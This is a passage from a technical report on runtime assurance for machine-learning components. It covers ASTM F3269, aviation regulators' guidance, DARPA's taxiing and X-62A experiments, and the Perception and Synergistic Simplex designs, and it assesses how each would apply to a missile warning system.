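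ASTM F3269 requires ("shall") the fallback to keep the system within the outer boundary. It only recommends ("should") that the designer choose a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms, and that the specification for the larger system state that rate. The standard is therefore stricter about missed dangers than about needless interventions, whereas the designers of Auto GCAS ranked non-interference above preventing collisions. Someone adapting F3269 to a warning system would probably want to make the false-alarm limit a requirement as well, because a needless intervention there could suppress a real warning or issue a false one.

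The second major demand is *coverage*, which is the set of conditions in which the design works. For each fallback, engineers work out all the conditions in which they can show, before the system enters service, that it keeps the system safe. They do the same for each monitor and the conditions in which it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is then

D = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

where each F is the set of conditions that one fallback can handle and each M is the set that one monitor can handle. A condition counts only if at least one fallback and at least one monitor work in it. Suppose a learned component can land a drone in winds of up to 40 knots, the monitor can detect its errors in winds of up to 35, and the fallback can land safely in winds of up to 25. The drone may then use the learned component only in winds of up to 25 knots. ASTM requires designers to stay within the coverage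 or develop more monitors and fallbacks to extend it.

Taken literally, the formula overstates coverage. Suppose one monitor watches for collisions and another for departures from the permitted area. If only the second works at night, the formula still counts night as covered, although nothing is watching for collisions. Nagarajan and colleagues require more than the formula: a monitor that can detect the learned component's misbehaviour and trigger a *suitable* fallback. Designers should probably calculate coverage separately for each hazard.

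Engineers have since tried the architecture on a real aircraft, in a taxiing demonstration for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### How much assurance the monitor needs

Civil aviation normally assures software before it flies. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in each decision can independently change that decision's outcome.

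A neural network fits this system badly. Engineers are supposed to trace code back to the requirements it fulfils, but no requirement corresponds to one of a network's millions of weights. Checking that tests exercise all of the code also reveals little, because a network performs much the same calculations on every image. A few images may pass this check without showing how the network handles other images.

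F3269 shifts the burden of proof from the learned component to the simpler monitor, switch and fallback. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these parts must meet the assurance level that the learned component's job would normally require. If the job requires level A, all three must meet level A. The published standard is slightly more flexible. It ties the level to a safety assessment of what would happen if the learned component failed, so a dangerous component still needs a rigorously developed monitor.

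Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion flight hours for the most serious failures in commercial aviation. Suppose a learned component does something that would cause a crash once every 1,000 hours. To meet the limit, the monitor and fallback could fail at most once in a million interventions. If they stopped 98 per cent of crashes, as Auto GCAS's designers hoped to, there would be a crash about every 50,000 hours, which is 20,000 times too often. If the learned component erred only once every 100,000 hours, the monitor and fallback could fail once in 10,000 interventions and still meet the limit. (This assumes, optimistically, that the situations in which the component errs are no harder for the monitor than others.) The quality of the learned component therefore matters a great deal, even though the proof of safety for a simplex design does not depend on it. ASTM advises designers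 not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component.

ASTM intends the 2021 edition to let designers upgrade the learned component after the first certification with as little repeated approval work as possible. This is useful for machine learning because developers often want to retrain a network when they have new data.

### What the regulators allow

F3269 is an industry standard, and complying with it does not by itself entitle an aircraft to fly. When ASTM wrote the second edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with functions of this kind. Regulators have since been working on machine learning more broadly, and they give monitors less credit than a reader of F3269 might expect.

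The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed formal guidance in November 2025. The concept paper asks developers for evidence about their data, training and testing, under the name "learning assurance". Where that evidence is incomplete, real-time monitoring with a conventional backup can help cover the remaining risk. A monitor can therefore make up for only part of the evidence, and the developer must still supply most of it for the learned component.

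As of mid-2025, SAE and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard on how to develop and certify aviation products that use machine learning. It focuses on developing the learned component well, so it would supplement a runtime monitor rather than replace one. Aviation has traditionally given limited credit for a backup. Under ARP4754A, an older SAE standard for aircraft systems, if a failure would be catastrophic, a level A backup can lower the level required of the main function, but only to level C. F3269 has no such floor and allows a component with no recognised assurance.

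The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work. It is not an approved method of showing compliance, so a developer cannot use it to claim credit for a monitor. The agency has taken an interest in runtime assurance, however. One of its software specialists co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues and contributed the standard's example of a machine-learning autopilot, in which the pilot serves as a second fallback.

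### Faults and deliberate deception

The monitor needs good data, and in F3269 the input manager is responsible for that. One kind of check rejects or corrects impossible values. For example, a 32-bit number can take billions of values, but a compass heading must be between 0 and 360 degrees. The other kind compares independent measurements using a known model of how the system behaves. If the altimeter shows a steep descent while the accelerometers and satellite navigation show level flight, at least one of them is wrong.

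These checks work well against faults, because sensors that break independently seldom produce errors that agree with each other and obey the laws of physics. An adversary can try to produce such errors. The second kind of check makes this harder, because the adversary has to falsify several measurements consistently. But the monitor relies on data that count as "assured", which means only that they passed the checks and not that they are true.

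ASTM lists "security" among the standard's keywords, but the requirements deal with invalid, corrupted and late data and do not discuss an adversary who fabricates plausible data. Hobbs and colleagues separate safety from security, which they define as freedom from harm by others, and their tutorial is mostly about safety. EASA's concept paper places attacks on machine learning under information security. For aircraft generally, a separate security standard (DO-326A in the United States, ED-202A in Europe) covers deliberate electronic interference, including forged data and malicious software.

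This division of labour makes sense for an airliner, where most bad data come from broken equipment, but it is a poor match for missile warning, where an adversary may have strong reasons to deceive the system. A security standard of this kind deals mainly with unauthorised access to a system and its data links. If an adversary creates a real heat source that resembles a missile, a healthy satellite will record it accurately and send genuine data over a secure link. Neither the safety standard nor the security standard seems to have been written for that case.

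### When runtime assurance is the wrong choice

Hobbs and colleagues rule out runtime assurance where a simple or exhaustively verified controller would do. They also want designers to ask whether the system is critical to safety or to the mission. If it is not, a monitor may only complicate the design, raise its cost and increase the testing and evidence required for certification. Runtime assurance is appropriate when the system is critical, only a complex controller can do the job and engineers cannot certify that controller in any other way.

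F3269 also requires a region in which both a monitor and a fallback demonstrably work. Without one, a system can meet every criterion that Hobbs and colleagues propose and still gain nothing from runtime assurance.

A learned filter for missile tracks, like the one developed for the SBIRS satellites, would meet most of the criteria for runtime assurance. Its errors could be catastrophic if it formed part of strategic warning, and nobody can verify it exhaustively. Tests could show whether a simpler filter performs well enough. Coverage is harder to establish, because engineers would have to identify, before the filter entered service, the situations in which a monitor can detect its errors. Auto GCAS can detect that a pilot is about to crash because it carries a map of the ground, which was surveyed in advance and does not move. A missile warning monitor has no comparable reference for checking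 which launches are real.

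## What did DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme demonstrate?

Assured Autonomy was a DARPA research programme on vehicles that depend on learned components. It aimed for "continual assurance", which has two parts according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). Engineers first gather provisional evidence that a system is safe and works correctly. They then keep monitoring and updating that evidence as the system operates and its surroundings change. Runtime assurance belongs to the second part.

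The programme began in about 2018. Its first phase took 18 months and had just ended when the agency published DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), and the Pentagon still listed the programme among its projects in May 2022. In the first phase, research teams put their tools on test vehicles in three settings:

| Setting | Test vehicle | Run by | Research teams |
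|---|---|---|---|
| Air | A small aircraft and a simulator | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT |
| Land | Polaris MRZR, a military vehicle | The US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories |
| Under water | An autonomous undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania |

On land, HRL combined computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model with a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from the model. Its software also sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles. The underwater vehicle inspected a structure on the seabed without a map of the area, completing in one mission work that would normally take several. DARPA describes the savings in time and energy as significant but gives no figures.

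In a live ground test, the aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

The programme's clearest example of runtime assurance is the system that Collins Aerospace built with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota for Deep Taxi, a Boeing test platform. A camera films the runway, a neural network estimates where the centreline is, and the aircraft steers by that estimate.

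*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network of this kind, supplied by an industrial partner, with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network takes a 360 by 200 pixel colour image from a camera on the wing and outputs the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A conventional controller turns these errors into steering commands.

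Darren Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sets the safety architecture two goals: keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and avoid stopping it unnecessarily. The design follows the first edition of ASTM F3269. Collins did not try to verify the network. Instead, three monitors that use conventional methods estimate the cross-track error for themselves:

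- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings from satellite navigation to track the aircraft's sideways movement. Collins prefers this estimate when it is available.
- The vision monitor looks for the painted centreline in camera images, using ordinary edge and pattern detection. The system uses it if GPS is unavailable or if the GPS error has grown larger than the vision error. Its estimate also resets the GPS monitor's position.
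- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best recent estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both of them are unavailable.

The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. As an illustration, a GPS velocity error of 5 centimetres a second makes the estimated position wrong by 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 1 centimetre per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t², which is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore cover only a short gap. The vision monitor doesn't drift, since it measures the distance to the line afresh in each image, but it needs a visible line.

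A monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to a contingency manager, which can also draw on a runway database, the aircraft's braking profiles, the camera's calibration and other known sources of error. The manager then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

The slow command is the cleverest part of the design because it can keep the aircraft moving when a basic simplex switch would stop it. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and may be pointing up to 5 degrees away from the line. At 10 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop and could drift 2.2 metres sideways on the way, so the manager must order a halt once the aircraft is 2.8 metres from the line. If the position estimate could also be wrong by 3 metres, the aircraft would have to halt even when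 it appears to be exactly on the line. At half the speed, the stopping distance falls to a quarter and the drift to about half a metre, so the aircraft can keep moving as long as its estimated position is within 1.5 metres of the line. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Cofer gives it the smaller role of helping the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt. This seems wise, because resemblance to the training data is only indirect evidence that the network's output is correct. If this monitor wrongly lets the aircraft resume, the three position monitors can still stop it.

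Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with proofs that the software meets them. It checked the architecture as a whole with assume-guarantee contracts, which specify how each part must behave when its inputs meet stated conditions. Such proofs rule out an important class of bugs in the switching logic but, like any simplex guarantee, assume accurate sensors and brakes.

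### A network trained only on mornings

To simulate a defect, Collins deliberately trained the network badly. It trained one version only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Light and shadows differ between these times, so the test scenes were unlike any in the training data. The engineers ran the morning-trained network without the monitors and again with them. In the video, the run without monitors shows the unsafe behaviour that the poor training was meant to produce. With the monitors, the system ordered the aircraft to slow or halt when it predicted too large a cross-track error. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the conference paper on the demonstration, concludes that the architecture can keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

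The test was fair in that Collins gave the monitors no information about what was wrong with the network. They did not need it because they measured the aircraft's position rather than the quality of the training. The same monitors should therefore detect a network failure caused by snow or a software bug, as long as they can still locate the aircraft.

It is unclear how well the system met its second goal, because Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rate of needless stops with either the defective network or a good one. Keeping the aircraft on the runway does not show that the system avoided needless stops, since a monitor that halted it every few metres would do the same. The command to slow down and the choice of monitors should reduce needless stops, but it is unclear by how much. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the architecture can work, but provides little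 evidence about how often it does.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component, a problem that applies well beyond taxiing. They can for a taxiing aircraft, because adding up velocities and finding a painted line are old techniques that take little code compared with a network of two million parameters.

The programme also addressed the same weakness at design time. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues described possible runway scenes in a language called Scenic and used the description to generate tests in the X-Plane flight simulator. They found cases in which Boeing's experimental system failed, traced the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures and improved its overall tracking. The monitors limit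 the damage from failures that this kind of testing misses.

### Vanderbilt's test for unfamiliar data

Collins could measure the aircraft's position without the network. When no independent measurement exists, a monitor can check whether the network's input resembles its training data. Vanderbilt University developed such monitors, and Koutsoukos explains them in detail in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

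One version uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the learned component, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of its error measures how unfamiliar an image is. The monitor compares a new image's error with the errors on calibration images that the developers kept out of the training. The new image's p-value is the fraction of calibration images with errors at least as large, so a p-value of 0.02 means that only 2 per cent of them were at least as unfamiliar.

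One low p-value proves little, because one familiar image in fifty will score 0.02 or less. The monitor therefore makes several slightly different reconstructions of the same image, or uses a short run of consecutive images, and combines the p-values:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

Here pₖ is the k-th p-value, and the integral averages over ε so nobody has to choose its value. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar data, M is 1 on average. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten of 0.05 give about 2,100. The monitor raises an alarm when M passes a threshold, though one version uses a running total based on M instead.

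Koutsoukos reports one clear error measure, from a set of airport images supplied by Boeing. The team trained the monitor on 23,403 images of aircraft and ground vehicles and calibrated it on another 5,841. The test set had 3,249 images of these familiar objects and 1,135 of people, a category absent from the training data that the monitor should have flagged as new. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one random image of a person and one of a familiar object, the monitor will rate the person as more unusual about 85 per cent of the time.

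That is much better than chance but far short of what safety would require. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90 per cent of the people would also wrongly flag about 43 per cent of the aircraft and vehicles. A taxiing aircraft that relied on this monitor alone would either stop constantly for false alarms or miss many people. The test may be unusually hard because a person on an airfield appears against the same background as a vehicle, but such a monitor has to notice unfamiliar objects in familiar settings.

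The other published results are less specific. In a driving simulator, a learned system had to stop a car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour between 1 and 3 metres short of a stationary car that was initially about 100 metres ahead. Rain in the training images was at most 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The researchers then changed the weather, which altered the images without affecting the road's grip. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, reports short detection delays and a "small number of false alarms". The monitor took about as long to run as the learned component. The researchers also tested the monitor on deliberately manipulated images in simulation and used it on an underwater vehicle that followed a pipe, where it could respond when the pipe disappeared from view.

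These monitors are themselves neural networks, which makes them awkward to use for runtime assurance. The statistical step is simple enough to verify, but it relies on a learned component to measure how unusual an input is, and nobody has proved that component correct. The monitors are probably more useful as an additional reason for doubt than as the verified monitor on which a safety case depends.

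### From the runway to the air

In the second phase, Collins and Boeing moved on to avoiding other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each plan a route around an approaching aircraft. A monitor predicts the other aircraft's path, compares it with both plans and selects one of the plans. The team tested the system with different meeting angles, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

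This is a harder problem than taxiing. The other aircraft broadcasts its position, but the monitor has to predict where that aircraft will go, so any guarantee depends on assumptions about how its pilot will behave. The protected aircraft also cannot stop in mid-air as it can on the ground, so the design needed a second planner.

Cofer and two colleagues also analysed the collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that can prove properties of neural networks. They confirmed that the network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which was unintended. The unintended behaviour supports having a monitor, but the analysis shows that engineers can sometimes verify a small network with a few numerical inputs.

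They cannot yet do the same for a large vision network. Cofer thinks that simple networks could reach even the most demanding level of aviation software assurance if their inputs are a small number of well-defined measurements, not images. In Cofer's account, neural networks are best at perception, which is also what engineers find hardest to verify. Vision "will continue to be a challenge" wherever an application needs the highest assurance. Cofer, one of the programme's leading engineers, lists runtime assurance as a useful tool alongside formal proof, better testing and checks for unfamiliar inputs, and does not present it as sufficient by itself.

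When the first phase ended, programme manager Sandeep Neema said that important work remained before the technology could be used in practice. He planned for the second phase to cover more hazards and handle changing surroundings better. A later DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, combines neural networks with explicit rules and reasoning. Its intended applications include autonomous intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which is closer to missile warning than taxiing is.

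### Learned agents in the X-62A

A separate DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, put learned components in control of a fighter, the X-62A VISTA. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses this heavily modified two-seat F-16 to test experimental flight controls. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI agents learned air combat through billions of simulated runs. The simulations had no rules against overstressing the airframe, so the developers added such rules before the agents flew.

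The aircraft already had a simplex-like safety system, which engineers had proved in the late 1990s. As The Air Current reports, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The engineers upgraded the computers in 2022 but left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said this allowed "completely unproven robots" to fly with no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

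The agents first flew in late 2022, and DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that in September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second apart. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Being able to make such rapid changes is a major practical benefit of a safety system that doesn't depend on the component it checks.

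The safety pilots never had to disengage the agents during the dogfights or, according to the programme's manager, during the flights leading up to them. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, adds that the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight. This is encouraging, but with only 21 flights, the true rate of pilot intervention could still be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These accounts also describe pilots' decisions and do not give the number of automatic safety trips.

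Military testing has since expanded. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared search-and-track pod to make 27 intercepts of other aircraft in eight flights. A parallel test series tested both an agent from another supplier and improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). By July, DARPA had an agent flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet, with a pilot in the cockpit who can switch back to human control (DARPA, 2026).

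The infrared intercepts bring a learned component closer to the kind of data that missile warning uses. They also expose a limit of the X-62A's protection, because its safety trips were built to keep the aircraft flying safely, not to check what its sensors have found. An agent could make a serious error, such as misreading a heat source and chasing the wrong aircraft, but if it flew smoothly and kept a safe distance, it might stay well within the flight limits and the trips would not trigger.

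### What made taxiing easier

Taxiing has four features that make runtime assurance practical, and missile warning shares only one of them, in part.

The monitor can use a surveyed runway as a fixed reference, as Auto GCAS uses a terrain map. Missile warning has only partial substitutes, such as the positions of known satellites and the laws of ballistic flight. A monitor can use these to identify an impossible track, but not to confirm a real attack.

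Missile warning only partly shares the taxiing system's access to independent measurements. GPS and inertial sensors can reveal errors in the taxiing network's output without using its camera, much as radar can reveal errors in an infrared satellite's. But the radar check comes minutes late and is not available everywhere, while Collins's monitors could check the network continuously from the start.

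A halted aircraft is almost always safe on an empty runway, so the contingency manager can stop the aircraft whenever the situation is uncertain, but a missile warning system has no harmless equivalent of stopping.

Finally, the taxiing test did not include anyone trying to deceive the aircraft. The selector uses the estimate from the monitor with the highest confidence. A strong, false GPS signal might cause the GPS monitor to report a wrong position with high confidence, and the selector could then choose it over a correct estimate from the camera. Collins had little reason to plan for such an attack in a test of poor training data. The designers of a missile warning monitor would have to assume that an adversary might study how it chooses between sensors and try to supply data that it would rate with high confidence.

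## Can the design protect perception as well as control?

A missile warning system is harder to protect with runtime assurance than a control system because it only perceives and reports. A monitor needs something to check the learned component's output against. When a learned component drives a car, the monitor can check its actions against the car's measured speed and position. A perception component's output is a claim about the state of the world, such as "the road is clear" or "this heat source is a missile". To check that claim, the monitor would need to know the true state, and engineers usually use a learned component because they have no simpler way to determine that state.

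*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) frames the problem using a *perception contract*, which gives, for each true state, the range of outputs that a perception component can produce without endangering the system. If a car is 20 metres behind a lorry, for example, the contract might allow any estimate from 18 to 21 metres. Engineers can check estimates against the contract in testing, where they know the true distance, but on the road that distance is unknown, so a monitor cannot determine which range applies.

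*ATOM-CBF* (2025) explains that a safety limit applies to the true state, so treating an estimate as the truth does not solve the problem. A second source of measurements would help, as satellite navigation did for the taxiing aircraft in DARPA's programme. But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second source is particularly difficult to find for computer vision, where there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

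### Perception Simplex

One solution is to have the monitor answer an easier question than the learned component does. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for self-driving cars. (Lui Sha, who proposed the original simplex design, is a co-author.) The paper reviews four fatal crashes under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the car failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person.

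Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid obstacles without classifying them as pedestrians or sofas, because it only needs to know which parts of the road are occupied. It can also ignore anything hidden behind a nearer obstacle, because avoiding the nearer one avoids both. This reduced detection task is simple enough for Depth Clustering, an older algorithm that uses geometry instead of machine learning.

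Depth Clustering uses data from lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers at fixed angles, so it records a column of points in each direction, starting with one on the road. The algorithm works up the column and calculates the slope between each point and the one below it. The slope is near zero on a flat road and near 90 degrees on the back of a van. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

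They prove when this must work. Suppose at least two beams hit a vertical surface. The slope starts at 0 degrees on the road, takes one intermediate value, and reaches 90 degrees between the two points on the surface. It has covered 90 degrees in two jumps, so at least one jump was 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. Beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for two of them to hit it. The result is a *detectability condition*, which the team first set out in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022):

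y ≥ kx + b

The algorithm always finds an obstacle at distance x if its height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to leaning surfaces, obstacles with a gap underneath, sloping roads and small errors in the measured distance.

A guaranteed detection distance gives a safe speed. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the braking deceleration and L the computing delay, the car can stop in time as long as its speed is no more than

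v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

In their example, the car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, the delay is a hundredth of a second, and the obstacle is the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. These values give a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres an hour. That limit implies that the algorithm can guarantee detection only to about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres in clear air. A lidar with more closely spaced beams would raise the limit. Bad weather can lower it. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth, which would reduce the limit in this example to about 12 metres per second.

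While the car is moving, the monitor compares its own list of obstacles with the learned component's. If the learned component has missed one that the car might hit before it could stop, the monitor overrides it and brakes to a full stop. Otherwise the learned component keeps control. For example, if a deer jumps into the road and the learned component misses it, the monitor brakes. If the learned component then detects the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car goes on to hit it, because the monitor cannot determine whether avoiding the deer would cause a worse crash with another vehicle.

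Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The scenes had 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that 153 had inaccurate labels and that the detector had found the remaining ten but split each into pieces. They therefore counted no misses. This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate trials would be, because the same obstacle appears in many frames; all ten split detections were of one vehicle.

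They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at different speeds and distances. In some runs, they deleted the vehicle from the learned component's output. When the protected car started below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first instant, which is the best any monitor could achieve. Above the limit, the protected car crashed more often than the car that braked immediately.

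### Knowing that something is there

Perception Simplex guarantees that the system detects an obstacle, but not that it identifies the obstacle correctly. This is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting almost anything. A missile warning system must also determine whether an event is a threat. Engineers could perhaps prove something similar for an infrared satellite, for example that it always records a heat source that stays above a certain brightness for a certain time. That would help prevent one kind of miss, but it would not distinguish a missile from a satellite launch or a sunlit cloud, which is what the Space Force wants machine learning to do.

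The guarantee also covers only missed obstacles, because the monitor does not correct the learned component when it reports an obstacle that does not exist. The monitor can also brake when there is no obstacle, because the detectability model doesn't cover the parts of Depth Clustering that reduce false detections. In a car, unnecessary braking wastes some time and makes the ride less comfortable. A warning system built the same way would have a proven limit on certain misses but not on false alarms.

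### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can make a car stop for obstacles that are not in its way. Its monitor doesn't detect lanes, so it may treat a vehicle parked in the next lane as a danger. The learned component does detect lanes, but safety standards normally prohibit a verified monitor from using unverified outputs. In May 2026, Bansal and several collaborators proposed *Synergistic Simplex*, which relaxes this rule and lets the monitor and the learned component exchange information.

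In one direction, the monitor sends the learned component the reason it rejected an action. It might send the location of a missed obstacle and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the monitor's check, the car follows it; otherwise, the fallback stops the car. This preserves the guarantee because the monitor still checks every action before the car carries it out.

In the other direction, the monitor uses some of the learned component's outputs. This is riskier, since an error in them could now affect the monitor. Whether it is allowed depends on how the output relates to the function that the monitor guards, which here is obstacle detection:

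- **Independent outputs are allowed.** Lane detection counts as independent because neither it nor obstacle detection takes the other's output as an input. If only obstacle detection fails, the lane information is still correct and the monitor works as before. If lane detection fails, the car might drift into oncoming traffic whatever the monitor does, and Perception Simplex never offered protection against that.
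- **Upstream outputs are prohibited.** These are outputs that obstacle detection itself relies on. Suppose a learned program cleans up the sensor data before the obstacle detector uses them, and it deletes a pedestrian by mistake. The detector then misses the pedestrian. If the monitor used the same cleaned data, it would miss the pedestrian too, so it would fail exactly when the car needed it.
- **Downstream outputs are left out.** These are outputs that rely on obstacle detection, such as a planned route. If the monitor used them, information would flow in a loop, which the proof does not cover.

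The same distinction would matter in a missile warning system. A monitor for a learned filter should not depend on learned software that turns raw heat readings into tracks, because the filter also depends on that software. A radar's own measurements would be independent as long as the filter did not use them and the radar's software did not use the filter's output.

Independence in this sense concerns how information flows, so two independent functions may still be likely to fail together. In the main experiments, a single end-to-end driving network, TransFuser++, detected both lanes and obstacles from the same cameras and lidar. Fog or an unfamiliar road could well cause errors in both at once. The theorem covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails but lane detection works.

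*Synergistic Simplex* gives formulas for the probability of unsafe behaviour if both fail. Suppose each fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to any function that uses the faulty output. The probability of unsafe behaviour is then 75 per cent with no monitor, 50 per cent with Perception Simplex and 62.5 per cent with the new design. For example, a monitor might detect an obstacle directly ahead but fail to brake because incorrect lane information places the obstacle in the next lane. The new design therefore protects less against combined failures than Perception Simplex does, but it causes fewer needless stops.

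### Tests with one hidden obstacle

The researchers tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each version of the system had ten runs in each of two situations:

| | Learned driver alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
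|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| Obstacle in the next lane: average time for completed routes | 10.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds | 15.1 seconds |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned driver hit it every time without protection, while the monitor stopped the car in all 20 runs of the two protected versions. The researchers made the learned driver drive as if the road were empty, so these runs test the monitor and don't measure how often the learned driver makes such mistakes.

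The second situation shows the benefit of lane information. Perception Simplex usually braked to a halt for an obstacle that the car would have passed safely. The new design brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. It completed seven routes out of ten, compared with one for Perception Simplex. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only ten runs its true completion rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The protected cars were slower than the learned driver, partly because the learned driver exceeded the speed at which the monitor could guarantee a stop.

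These tests covered only the link from the learned component to the monitor, because TransFuser++ cannot accept new constraints and plan again. A separate test of the link from the monitor back to the learned component used a planner that can, in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the monitor needed to brake. This suggests that reporting a mistake to a learned component can be much better than only overriding it. No experiment used both links, so the results don't show how well they work together.

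### Ten assumptions

*Synergistic Simplex* lists the assumptions behind its proofs and tests:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sound verification | Any action that the monitor approves really is safe. |
| A safe starting state | The system starts in a state from which the fallback can always keep it safe. |
| Valid conditions | The monitor's software is operating in the conditions for which engineers analysed it. |
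| Spread of faults | A fault passes from one function to another that depends on it with a certain probability. |
| One endpoint | All functions eventually feed into a single planning or control function. |
| No loops | Information never flows back to an earlier function. |
| A reliable monitor | The monitor never makes an error. This applies to Perception Simplex, and the new design drops it because its monitor uses learned outputs. |
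| No sensor failure | Every sensor gives correct measurements on time, with no dropouts or corrupted signals. |
| Static obstacles | Obstacles do not move. |
| Correct lane detection | The lane information is right in the situations tested. |

The assumption about sensors matters most for missile warning. The researchers reasonably leave sensor failures to other methods, but a perception monitor has only sensor data to work with. If the lidar doesn't record a wall, the geometric algorithm won't find it, however carefully engineers have verified the code. Bansal and colleagues make a similar exclusion in the original design, allowing for fog and dust but not for an attacker who sends false signals to the lidar.

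The guarantee assumes static obstacles, but it also holds for obstacles that are moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. Missiles move, so a monitor for missile warning would need a new analysis, probably based on the physics of rocket flight.

### Other ways to check perception

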